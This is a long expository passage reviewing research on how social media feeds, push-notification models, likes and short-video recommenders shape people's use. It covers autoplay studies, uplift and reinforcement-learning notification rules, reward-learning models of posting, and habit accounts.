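Researchers sometimes explain their findings by comparing feeds to slot machines, even when their data cannot test the comparison. In the survey reported in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking*, people who used social networks for enjoyment tended to check them more often and to report more problematic use. The paper suggests that feeds encourage such use by offering uncertain rewards, as slot machines do. But the survey measured people's motives, not the timing of their rewards, and people would also often check a feed that was reliably enjoyable.

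Heavy use has explanations that don't involve reward timing. In *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction, in the economist's sense of habit formation combined with self-control problems. A feed with perfectly regular rewards could create both. Their estimate comes from a 2020 experiment, described in a paper from Brookings (2026), that recruited about 2,000 American adults and measured their use of six apps with software on their phones.

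The best reply is that the comparison does not require a calibrated schedule. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* itself accepts that online social feedback is variable and intermittent in a way that can sustain motivation. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* argues that uncertain rewards help make an activity addictive. It cites experiments in which animals rewarded on a variable ratio later took more risks than animals rewarded on a fixed ratio, and animals given amphetamine on a variable ratio sought the drug more.

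This reply supports a weaker claim, that uncertain rewards can increase motivation, but it doesn't show how much of an evening's scrolling the uncertainty explains. The monkeys that preferred advance information about their drinks suggest that people may also swipe just to find out what comes next. A direct test would show two groups the same posts, with the good ones evenly spaced for one group and irregularly spaced for the other.

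A case study in *WatchLens* (2026), which describes software for running experiments on video recommendation, comes fairly close to testing the slot-machine view, that unpredictable rewards keep people watching. The researchers kept the interface, the main feed and a pool of 1,000 popular short videos the same, and changed only how the system chose recommendations on the page where a video plays. People watched more videos and stayed longer when the system recommended videos similar to the current one. If anything, this counts against the slot-machine view, since similar videos are presumably less surprising, but people may just have liked them more.

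### Removing the next item, or interrupting it

The last page of a newspaper and the credits of a television episode are stopping cues, which give people an occasion to decide whether to go on. Infinite scroll removes these cues, and so does autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. This argument against endless feeds doesn't depend on unpredictable rewards. Experimenters can test it by restoring stopping cues and measuring what happens.

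The clearest result comes from Netflix, which is not a social feed. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular viewers in the United States to turn autoplay off or leave it on for 10 to 17 days, and compared their viewing records with those of the previous six months. Before the study, they had watched for about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes, even though the gap between one video and the next grew by only 24 seconds.

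Both groups watched more during the study than before it, probably because they were thinking about Netflix, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. The records also count video that played to an empty room or a sleeping viewer, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep. Some of the daily difference between the groups may therefore be video that nobody was watching.

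Even so, the result is useful because rewards on Netflix are fairly predictable. Participants spent 86% of their viewing time on series, so they usually knew what was coming next. Autoplay prolonged their sessions even though the viewing was not much like gambling. Almost all of them had said beforehand that they felt in control of their time on Netflix. About half of those who turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient.

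Evidence on infinite scroll itself is weaker. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) used a fictitious app to compare an endless feed with one that made people react to each post before they could see the next. People said they paid more attention to individual posts but found the constant reacting annoying. Having to react added work as well as a stopping point, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of removing endless scroll.

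Most recent field experiments keep endless scrolling and interrupt the user. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long study of 104 people. After someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes, software on their phone randomly showed a pop-up suggesting a break, vibrated with increasing strength, or slowly covered the screen with dark spots. Although people could dismiss the pop-up with one tap, it stopped them fastest, with a median time of 7 seconds, compared with 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the spots began.

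The study had no group without interruptions, so it can't show how much sooner people stopped than they otherwise would have. In 13.7% of cases, the next long session began within five minutes. People low in impulsivity rated the types of interruption about the same, but highly impulsive people found the pop-up the most effective. They may benefit most from a clear signal to stop, which an endless feed lacks.

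People who notice a signal to stop don't always stop. In *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested a similar pop-up on 72 people, who took an average of three and a half minutes to stop. That average is not comparable with a median of 7 seconds, because a few people who keep scrolling for a long time can raise it a lot. Sleepy participants were more likely to accept the suggestion to stop but less likely to act on it.

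Interruptions can also come when people check social media, before they start scrolling. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025) tested three interventions on young users, including a prompt that appeared every fifth time they opened social media. The interventions halved participants' tendency to use social media during school hours and gave them nearly 16 more minutes of uninterrupted time at night. The effects were strongest among heavy users and people with low self-control.

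## Notifications sent by learned models

A feed can only engage people who have opened the app, so platforms send push notifications to bring others back. Some report an event the user is waiting for, such as a direct message, and must be sent immediately. Many are optional, such as a recommended post or a colleague's birthday, and the system has to choose whether to send anything, what to send and when. Mistakes do more harm here than in a feed, because a user can scroll past a dull post, but one irritated by a dull notification may turn off all future ones or delete the app.

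### The uplift rule

The simplest approach is to predict whether the user will click and to send the notification if the chance is high enough. The trouble is that the people most likely to click are often the ones who would have opened the app anyway. A better rule compares two predictions about the same person:

send if P(visit | sent) − P(visit | not sent) > expected cost of sending

The left side is called the uplift. The cost covers annoyance, muting and uninstalling, measured here in lost future visits.

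This example uses invented numbers for two users. Ana opens the app most evenings, and her chance of visiting tonight is 0.90 without a notification and 0.91 with one. Ben has mostly stopped using the app, and his chance is 0.10 without a notification and 0.16 with one. If each notification has a 0.001 chance of leading the user to mute the app, and muting loses 20 future visits, the expected loss per notification is 0.02 visits. The system should therefore notify Ben, whose uplift of 0.06 exceeds that loss, but not Ana, whose uplift is only 0.01. A system that predicted clicks would probably notify Ana instead, because she clicks on far more of the notifications she gets.

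Platforms can't observe how the same person would behave both with and without a notification on the same evening, so they estimate uplift by withholding some notifications at random. Instagram did this with its daily digests, according to *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026). Instagram trained a neural network on the difference between users who got the digest and users who didn't, then sent digests only where the predicted uplift was highest. It sent far fewer digests, and engagement held steady.

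LinkedIn used a variant for notifications that can wait. As *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) explains, a click model first discarded the weak ones, and a second model then looked for a good moment within a window of a few hours to a few days. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, give the rule:

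send if [P(visit | sent) − P(visit | not sent)] / P(visit | not sent) > τ

Dividing by the chance of an unprompted visit favors people who seldom visit. Ana's ratio is about 0.01 and Ben's is 0.6. The threshold τ stands in for the annoyance a notification causes, but LinkedIn did not calculate it from any measure of that annoyance. Engineers tried different values on live users, which usually took one to three weeks because changes in how often people visit take days to show up.

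### Counting later visits

A single notification rarely drives a user away, but a series of them might. Several companies have therefore used reinforcement learning, which also accounts for later rewards, to decide whether to send each one.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's version. The company had been filtering notifications with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like the score of a post in a feed. For each notification, the new model estimated the total future reward if the system sent it, Q(send), and if the system didn't, Q(drop). Interactions and activity on Facebook earned reward, and each notification sent incurred a penalty. The system sent a notification when Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by a large enough margin.

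A separate controller kept adjusting that margin so that the new system sent notifications at about the same rate as the old one. The model therefore affected who got notifications more than how many went out. In a live test, it performed as well as the old system at first, then better as it retrained each day on responses to its own choices. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions" for the types of notification it handled.

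At LinkedIn, Yuan and colleagues replaced the threshold rule with a model that, every few hours, either sent the top notification in a user's queue or put it back. The model used the user's last visit, the number of recent notifications and the badge count (the number shown on the app's icon). Its only reward was a visit before the next decision. Yuan and colleagues could have added a penalty for each user who disabled notifications, but without one, annoyance mattered only if it reduced visits.

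Yuan and colleagues trained their model on past records because letting an untrained model experiment on users would have annoyed them. The records covered a week and came from a small share of members, for whom the old system had sometimes acted at random. But in a simulation, only 38 of 128 models trained on the same records with different settings did better than the policy that had produced the records. The team therefore needed a way to estimate from past data which models were good before trying any on real people.

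The model Yuan and colleagues chose raised the number of sessions by 0.30% in a week-long test while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. Users also unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often, which they attribute mainly to the lower volume. They acknowledge that a week is short. Irritation that builds over months would not appear in the training data or the test. LinkedIn deployed the system fully, and *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one that also handles notifications meant to go out almost immediately, for which a decision not to send is final.

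### Twitter's 33-day test

A model that considers only the next response will always send a notification. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that sending one always creates some chance that it will be opened. Twitter had been dealing with this by limiting notifications per day and sending only those whose predicted chance of being opened passed a hand-tuned cutoff.

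O'Brien and colleagues looked for the delayed harm in streaks of opened or ignored notifications. People who had just opened several in a row were more likely than usual to open the next, and people who had ignored several were less likely. A run of good notifications may build trust, but someone who ignores Twitter on weekdays and opens everything at weekends would produce the same pattern, whatever Twitter sent. The team couldn't separate the two explanations with their data, so they tried several guesses about how much of the pattern was causal. For each guess, they calculated the lowest chance of opening that justified sending a notification, given the user's streak and type (one of six).

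The test ran for 33 days. The table compares four of the rules with the hand-tuned cutoff.

| Rule | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned rule, 20% of the pattern causal, limit raised by two | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
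| Learned rule, 40% causal, usual limit | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer the third rule, which beat the old system on all of these measures. A company that cared only about daily users would have picked the second rule, the most indiscriminate, because it brought in the most people over 33 days. Under that rule, the number of users who kept notifications on fell by 0.08%, too little to distinguish from chance, because few people change that setting in any given month.

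Counting daily users also makes notifications look more effective, since anyone who opens one counts as active that day. The learned rule maximized future opens rather than visits that would not have happened otherwise, so Ana's open would have counted in full. Twitter's records omitted occasions when the system withheld a notification, which made uplift hard to estimate.

Newer systems have mostly improved the predictions, and the gains have been small. LinkedIn added a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between members and content, to help decide which notifications to send. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025) reports a 0.07% rise in sessions and a 0.10% rise in weekly users. Kuaishou now uses a generative recommender to propose notification content. The first version described in *HGenPush* (2026) proposed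 only videos and raised daily users by 0.126% and the click rate by about 1%. The complete version also proposes authors the user is likely to trust.

Douyin used uplift to plan how many notifications each user would get the next day, within a total budget. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) tests a replacement over 14 days and measures "negative experience" by counting the users who revoke permission to send notifications. This count leaves out users who are annoyed but keep notifications on.

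### Who writes the messages

Most of these messages openly appeal to a social drive. News that someone has mentioned you or commented on your photo appeals to the desire to belong, and news that your post is doing well appeals to the desire for status. A message that an acquaintance has posted offers novelty, and Instagram has added a deadline to its live video alerts: "Watch it before it ends!" LinkedIn's work anniversary notifications give people a reason to congratulate a colleague they might not otherwise have thought about.

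People devised these types of message and usually also write the wording, with blanks for names and numbers. The model then selects among the messages. Duolingo, a language-learning app rather than a social feed, has described this process in unusual detail. Its staff write a pool of practice reminders and test each new one on a small number of learners. Software used to pick from the pool at random. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains how a bandit algorithm replaced random selection. The algorithm tries each reminder, records how often it works and gradually favors the better ones.

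The algorithm learned from about 200 million reminders. Duolingo Research, which released the data, counts a reminder as successful if the learner responds within two hours. Raw success rates would have been misleading because some reminders go only to people with long streaks of daily practice, many of whom would have done a lesson whatever the message was. So Duolingo compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner, which deals with part of the problem that Ana illustrates.

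The data also showed that a reminder works best when it is new to the learner. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best message and repeat it until it stopped working, so the engineers made theirs penalize any reminder the learner had seen recently. The penalty fades over time, following the forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. Yancey and Settles, who published the method in 2020, reported 0.5% more daily users and 2% better retention of new users.

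In its post, Duolingo jokes that readers have probably felt guilty about swiping a reminder away. Boykis, writing about the system in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, describes feeling "super guilty" every time a reminder arrives. A person wrote that reminder and may well have intended the guilt. The bandit only has a record of which template led to a lesson, not of whether anyone felt guilty, and it would keep sending the message for as long as it worked.

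Language models can now write the wording too, so more of what attracts users would be found by automated search rather than designed by people. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) warns that past records are a poor guide to new kinds of message because they cover only what earlier systems sent. The records also overrepresent keen users because they leave out people who have turned notifications off. The paper recommends treating limits on opt-outs, complaints and the risk of uninstalling as fixed constraints, so that no increase in clicks can justify exceeding them.

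### Batching and silencing

None of the company tests above included questions about how people felt. Academic experiments have, but they changed all of a phone's notifications, not just those from social media.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to spend two weeks receiving notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. This is likely because people who know when the next batch is coming have no reason to check before then, while people who get no notifications are left wondering what has come in.

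In a smaller study, *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2017), Pielot and Rello had 30 volunteers turn off all alerts for 24 hours and found the same mixture of effects. The volunteers felt less distracted and got more done than on a normal day. But some worried that they weren't replying as fast as others expected, and they felt less connected to their friends.

Silencing a phone may not reduce checking. In *Sound of Silence* (2022), Liao and Sundar examined screen-time records from 138 iPhone users and found that those who kept their phones on silent picked them up more often. The study did not assign the setting at random, so people who check constantly may just have less use for a sound. The psychologist Larry Rosen told CBS News in *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017) that about half of all checks happen without an alert. If that is right, muting an app removes only some of the prompts to check,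 and the rest come from the user's own wish to know what is going on.

### Whether Instagram withholds likes

According to a popular claim, Instagram hides some of the likes a post has received and releases them later in a burst to bring the user back. This goes further than anything in the published systems.

The claim comes largely from Dopamine Labs, a California startup that sold other apps code for timing rewards. Its cofounder Ramsay Brown told CBS News in April 2017 that Instagram was holding likes back and that an algorithm chose when each user would see them. In January 2018 his colleague Matt Mayberry told The Globe and Mail that the practice was common knowledge in the industry. As Quartz relayed the claim, Instagram released likes gradually to people who didn't use the app enough, expecting them to be disappointed and check again.

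Instagram's cofounder and chief technology officer, Mike Krieger, denied the claim within days. An answer to Dundon's question *Does Instagram withhold likes to increase usage?*, on a forum for checking doubtful claims, quotes Krieger as saying, "To be super clear, we don't do this." Capital FM reproduces Krieger's explanation that likes may show up late because of "replication lag", the time it takes to copy data between servers. Krieger also said Instagram tried to make notifications timely without sending too many.

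Dopamine Labs then admitted, in posts that BroBible collected, that it had no privileged sources at Instagram and was relying on public statements and industry practice. It narrowed its claim to say that Instagram bundles its push notifications about likes and uses an algorithm to decide when to send them. Andy Coravos, who had helped spread the original story, asked Krieger why a notification could arrive hours after the like had appeared in the app, but Krieger did not answer.

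The narrower claim, that Instagram delays alerts, is plausible, and LinkedIn has openly described a queue that holds notifications until a better time to send them. One skeptic in the forum answer, Gil Eyal of the influencer-data company HYPR, thought Instagram wasn't capable of timing messages for each user, but this objection is weak because Instagram's parent company published Horizon the same year. Nobody has produced a document, an insider or a measurement to support the separate charge that Instagram shows a false count to people who have opened the app to look.

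Outside researchers could test it with fairly few resources by setting up accounts, having other accounts like their posts at recorded times, and logging when each like appears in the count. Server lag should delay likes about equally for everyone, whereas Mayberry's version predicts longer delays for accounts whose owners have stopped opening the app.

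## Likes and follower counts as rewards for posting

If likes act as rewards, people who get more of them should post more often. Psychologists have tested this with a model from animal research, and companies and economists have tested it by giving randomly chosen users more attention. Likes make people post more, but the average effect is small and may be close to zero for the people who post most.

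### A model of when to post again

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) compares a person posting pictures to a rat that can press a lever for food whenever it wants. Each post corresponds to a lever press, and the likes correspond to food. In the model, the user decides only how long to wait before posting again, a delay written τ (tau).

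Posting too soon and waiting too long both have a cost. Taking and uploading pictures is work, and more so in quick succession, so the model sets the effort cost at C/τ, which falls as the delay grows. C is larger for people who find posting a chore. Waiting means missing likes that the user could have been collecting. This opportunity cost is R̄τ, where R̄ is the average net reward the user has come to expect. If a post gets R likes, the net reward is:

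δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

This is a reward prediction error, like the one used to explain unpredictable rewards, but with the costs of effort and waiting built in.

The best delay makes the two costs together as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives C/τ² = R̄, so:

best τ = √(C/R̄)

Suppose C is 16 and the reward rate R̄ is 1, with delays measured in days. The best delay is then four days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best delay falls to two days. Quadrupling the reward rate therefore only doubles the rate of posting, because posting faster takes more effort.

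Users in the model don't calculate any of this. Their delays vary at random around a typical value, which shifts after each post in proportion to:

α × (this delay − previous delay) × δ

If a user waited longer than last time, the typical delay grows when δ was positive and shrinks when it was negative. The estimate of R̄ also rises or falls with δ. The learning rate α sets the size of these changes, so a user with α near zero posts at about the same rate whatever the response. The user in this model finds a good delay by trial and error, much as a ranking system finds a good post.

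The model predicts shorter delays at higher reward rates on both ratio and interval schedules. Evidence for the model therefore supports the idea that likes are rewards, but can't show that they arrive on a slot machine's schedule.

### A million posts and a short experiment

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 users. About half were on Instagram. The rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people have less financial reason to collect likes. They compared their model with one in which each user posts at a steady average rate regardless of likes.

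The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users. Instagram users waited about 18% less time before posting again, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%.

Under the square-root formula, a 1% rise in R̄ should shorten the best delay by about 0.5%. Measured delays fell by less: 0.34% on Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% on the forums. This comparison is rough because R̄ is itself an estimate from the model, but it suggests that people adjust in the right direction without fully optimizing.

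A model in which likes drive posting could fit the data better than one that assumes a steady posting rate, even if likes had no effect. For example, someone on a beach holiday may take better pictures, post more of them and get more likes, without the likes causing the extra posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People took 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. This shows that likes can make people post faster, at least among recruits in a short online session with little else to do.

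Some users hardly responded to likes. Grouping people by their fitted parameters produced four clusters, and in one of them the steady-rate model clearly fit better. Each like also seemed to matter less to people with many followers, both on Instagram and in the experiment.

### Approval given at random

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes the largest test, an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter chose a third of them at random and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16 for two weeks. These users averaged 724 likes, retweets and replies during the boost, compared with 269 for the others. But the median was eight in both groups, so a minority of accounts got most of the extra engagement.

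Over the next two weeks, the boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that a single extra response added an average of about 8 seconds to a user's time over those two weeks, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1% of users. A simpler statistical method gave an average of less than one second, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Users also wrote about one more tweet for every 24 extra responses.

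Experiments on Facebook and Reddit found that people post more when they get more feedback. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) cites a 2016 experiment by Eckles and colleagues in which Facebook encouraged people to give their friends more feedback. A 10% increase in feedback led to 0.7% more posts. Srinivasan's own experiment used more than a thousand automated Reddit accounts to add comments, written by an OpenAI language model, to randomly chosen posts. Users who got three of these comments wrote about 15% more posts over the following week than users who got none.

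The comments illustrate a weakness of proxies. They looked like human attention, and authors responded to them, although no person had written them. But authors who got six comments posted no more than usual, apparently because other users noticed something odd. Those users downvoted the comments more and accused the accounts of being bots more often. Srinivasan also found that well-received comments increased posting and badly received ones reduced it, but that analysis was done after the results were in, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

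Large bursts of attention have larger effects. Srinivasan found that Reddit authors posted 183% more per day in the month after a post went viral, and that TikTok users posted 190% more. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes made a substantial difference and the next 200 added fairly little. Attention may not explain all of these increases, because going viral isn't random and can also bring money on TikTok.

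Experiments on awards and other recognition have had mixed results. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, found that attention and recognition can lead users of an image-sharing network to create more. Burtch and colleagues found the same for awards on Reddit. Mummalaneni and colleagues review a study by Lu and colleagues in which people who received a digital badge posted more but at first consumed less of what others posted. Two smaller experiments on approval from peers found no significant effect, possibly because they had too few participants to detect a small one. Users seem to value being able to give awards. Reddit removed awards in September 2023 and, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), brought them back the following May in response to users' feedback.

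### Learning to express outrage

Approval may also change what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize outrage, then used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom security officers dragged off a United Airlines plane.

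When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate accounts for how much the person tweeted and the response to their other tweets. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could build up over time. It could also level off, since they found a weaker effect among people who had been tweeting for longer.

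Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes change what people post. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary new network and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes, and participants chose them more often as the session went on. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed favored outrage from the first choice, and likes then influenced them less. In the second experiment, people who had seen a calm feed got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead.

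Approval can therefore teach people to express calm as well as outrage. But participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as they could, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, not how much they care about its approval in ordinary life.

Twitter audiences tend to reward outrage. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a finding by Brady and colleagues that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. *Morality in the anthropocene* offers an evolutionary reason for this tendency. In small groups whose members depended on each other, people benefited from sympathizing with victims and punishing wrongdoers. Expressing outrage can also raise a person's standing, although *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* treats the link between this kind of status signaling and the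 brain's reward system as hypothetical.

Outraged posts can increase without people becoming angrier. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had felt when they wrote a tweet, and asked others to judge that outrage from the text. The readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage.

### Teenagers and likes

Public like and follower counts might matter more to teenagers, who often care a lot about their standing among peers. *Neurobiological sensitivity to popular peers moderates daily links between social media use* (Maza, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these counts may amplify the value teenagers place on status.

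Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the model of Lindström and colleagues to 1.7 million Instagram posts from 2014 and 2015. They compared 7,718 users estimated to be 13 to 19 years old with 8,895 users in their thirties. The average learning rate was 44% higher among the teenagers, but individuals within each group varied so much that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations, and the two groups overlapped almost completely.

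The model also measures individuals poorly. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates, the fitted rates correlated at only 0.18 with the true ones. This is enough to detect a difference between the averages of two large groups, but not to identify which teenagers are most sensitive to likes.

In a separate experiment, 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 posted memes for 14 minutes. Their posts got about 30 likes each in the first half and 6 to 18 in the second. After the drop, mood fell by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale in the younger group and by 2.7 points in the older one. The drop did not change the younger group's posting speed any more than the older group's. Likes may affect how teenagers feel without much affecting how often they post, and counting posts alone would not reveal the effect on mood.

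### Posting from habit

Frequent posters may not be responding to likes at all. In *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that likes motivate people at first, but that repetition turns posting into a habit. A cue such as boredom, sitting on the couch or seeing the app's icon then prompts them to post, however many likes their last post got.

Anderson and Wood first used Instagram data from the same source as Lindström and colleagues. Likes sped up the next post mainly among infrequent posters. The evidence was weak, partly because the records don't show when each like arrived, so some may have come after the next post. Anderson and Wood therefore tracked 121 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes during the day and counted new reactions.

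People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a well-received post, but people with strong habits did not. The habitual posters said they cared about reactions at least as much as the others did, and they expected positive reactions to make them post more. Their prediction was wrong, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people why they use social media.

The dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* found a similar pattern among 400 Twitter users over two weeks. In a second study of 320 people, habitual scrollers were also less likely than others to linger on an especially interesting tweet.

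If cues control posting, a change of layout should disrupt it. In April 2007, Facebook made friends' posts more prominent and added a prompt inviting users to say what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared posting in the months before and after. People who had been posting about once a week waited roughly 10% less between posts, while daily posters waited roughly 40% longer and later returned to their old pace. In an earlier paper, Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 redesign also slowed posting only among frequent users. Neither redesign had a control group, so other events at the time could have contributed, but they would have had to affect the two kinds of user in opposite ways.

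The Twitter experiment gives the habit account some support. The users who responded most to extra attention tended to have old accounts that they no longer used regularly. However, heavy users had less room to increase their time on Twitter. The responsive users also had more followers than average, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that likes mean less to people with many followers.

The habit account might also explain part of the age difference on Instagram. The teenagers posted every 2.2 days on average and the adults every 1.3 days, so the teenagers may have seemed more sensitive to likes because fewer of them had strong posting habits.

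A weak response to a few extra likes doesn't show that posting is habitual, because reward learning can produce one too. Someone who has posted for years knows roughly how many likes to expect, and one popular post should hardly change that. A better test would reduce likes for months and change nothing else. Frequent posters who still care about the reward should eventually post less, while habitual posters should continue much as before. Experimenters could also change the app's layout but not the likes, which should disrupt only the habitual posters. Running both tests on the same people would show how much habit and reward learning each contribute to posting.

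The distinction matters for how people understand their own use, because many frequent users call it an addiction. In a later study by Anderson and Wood, reported by Nature Asia, Instagram users who were prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control and blamed themselves more.

### Follower counts and hidden likes

Likes start from zero with each post, while a follower count accumulates over years and appears on the user's profile, where strangers can compare it with other people's. This makes it a much better marker of status than the likes on a single photo. It also has practical value, since more followers usually means a larger audience for the next post.

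In a 2013 paper, Toubia and Stephen tested how much people value followers by adding fake ones to randomly chosen Twitter accounts. According to Mummalaneni and colleagues, the paper concluded that people post both because they enjoy it and because they care about their image, and that image matters more. If so, someone who posts mainly to gain followers may have less reason to post once they have enough.

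The counts are easy to fake outside experiments too, since a bought like adds as much to the public total as a real one. Buying likes was common on Instagram in the years Anderson and Wood studied, so they excluded 264 accounts that averaged more than 1,000 likes per post.

Some platforms have tried hiding these counts. In 2019 Instagram began a test in Canada that hid a post's like total from everyone except its author, and soon extended it to other countries. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later said that hiding likes had a smaller effect than the company expected on how people felt and how they used the app. In October 2021 The New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that people had interacted less with posts and advertisements when the totals were hidden. The company had hoped the change would reduce teenagers' social anxiety and lead young users to share more photos,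 but the newspaper reported that neither happened. By then, Instagram had given all users the option to hide likes.

Authors could still see their own totals, so the test removed a public comparison but kept most of the reward for posting. It therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if authors couldn't see their likes either.

What a platform makes public also affects how people rate posts. YouTube hid public dislike totals in November 2021 after finding in an experiment that hiding them made people less likely to gang up on a video to drive up its total. In June 2024, X stopped showing which posts a user had liked, and its owner, Elon Musk, said that likes then rose sharply.

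### Who controls the reward

The audience gives the likes, but the ranking system decides how large the audience is. Roughly:

expected likes = number of people who see the post × chance that a viewer likes it

If 5% of viewers like a photo, it will get about 10 likes from 200 viewers and 100 likes from 2,000. An author who sees only the likes can't easily tell whether people enjoyed the photo less or fewer people saw it. A platform therefore changes the reward whenever it changes the ranking, even if no one intends this. It doesn't have to hold likes back, as Instagram was rumored to do.

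Brady and colleagues make the same point about outrage. When engagement ranking promotes angry posts, as it did at X, the people who write them get more approval. Other users also see more outrage in their feeds and may conclude that it is normal.

A company could deliberately use its control over which posts are shown to keep people posting. Srinivasan models a platform whose users care most about the first few likes they receive. The platform can gain by showing some low-quality posts, because the attention keeps the people who wrote them posting, and some of their later posts will be good. In the model, a planner who also counted these users' enjoyment would show even more low-quality posts.

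Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest a more targeted method. They would rank posts by:

score = P(engagement) × (1 + λθ)

Here θ is the estimated extra time the author would spend on the platform after one more response, and λ is the weight the platform gives to that time. Suppose two posts each have a 0.10 chance of engagement and λ is 0.5. If the first post's author has a θ of 0.12 minutes, the average for the least responsive 99% of users, the post scores 0.106. If the second post's author has a θ of 2.36 minutes, the average for the top 1%, the post scores 0.218. The second post would still rank slightly ahead of the first if readers were only half as likely to engage with it.

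There is no evidence that Twitter adopted this formula. It would rank authors by their susceptibility to attention, which the platform would estimate from behavior without knowing whether people came back because they were pleased, lonely or worried about their standing. In the Twitter data, the highest values of θ tended to belong to longstanding users who had stopped visiting regularly, so the formula would boost those users most.

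## How short-video feeds infer what holds each viewer

Twitter needed a large experiment to estimate how strongly each author responds to attention. Estimating what a viewer will watch is much easier, especially on an app like TikTok that shows one short video at a time. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, shows new users videos before they have named any interests and adjusts to how long they watch each one.

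### One video at a time

In a feed of text and pictures, several posts often share the screen, and the app can't be sure which one the user is looking at. A short video fills the screen, so the app can attribute the time before the next swipe to that video. This gives the app a watch time for every video, even if the user never taps anything, and even a swipe after one second is evidence about what holds the user's attention.

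The measurements also come quickly. A viewer watching videos that average 15 seconds gets through 240 in an hour, compared with two half-hour television episodes.

Every video a user sees produces a watch time, but likes are much rarer. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 real users. On average, users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, and those with the least personalized liked 3%.

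Watch time is a noisy signal. A video sometimes plays to the end because the viewer has put the phone down, and viewers sometimes swipe away from videos they are enjoying because their bus has arrived. A few such errors matter less among hundreds of observations, as long as they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

### Four finished videos

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how fast such observations add up. Suppose 5% of viewers are highly responsive to videos about restoring furniture. Responsive viewers finish 70% of these videos, and everyone else finishes 20%. If P is the estimated probability that a viewer is responsive, then after the viewer finishes one of the videos:

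new P = 0.7 × P / [0.7 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P)]

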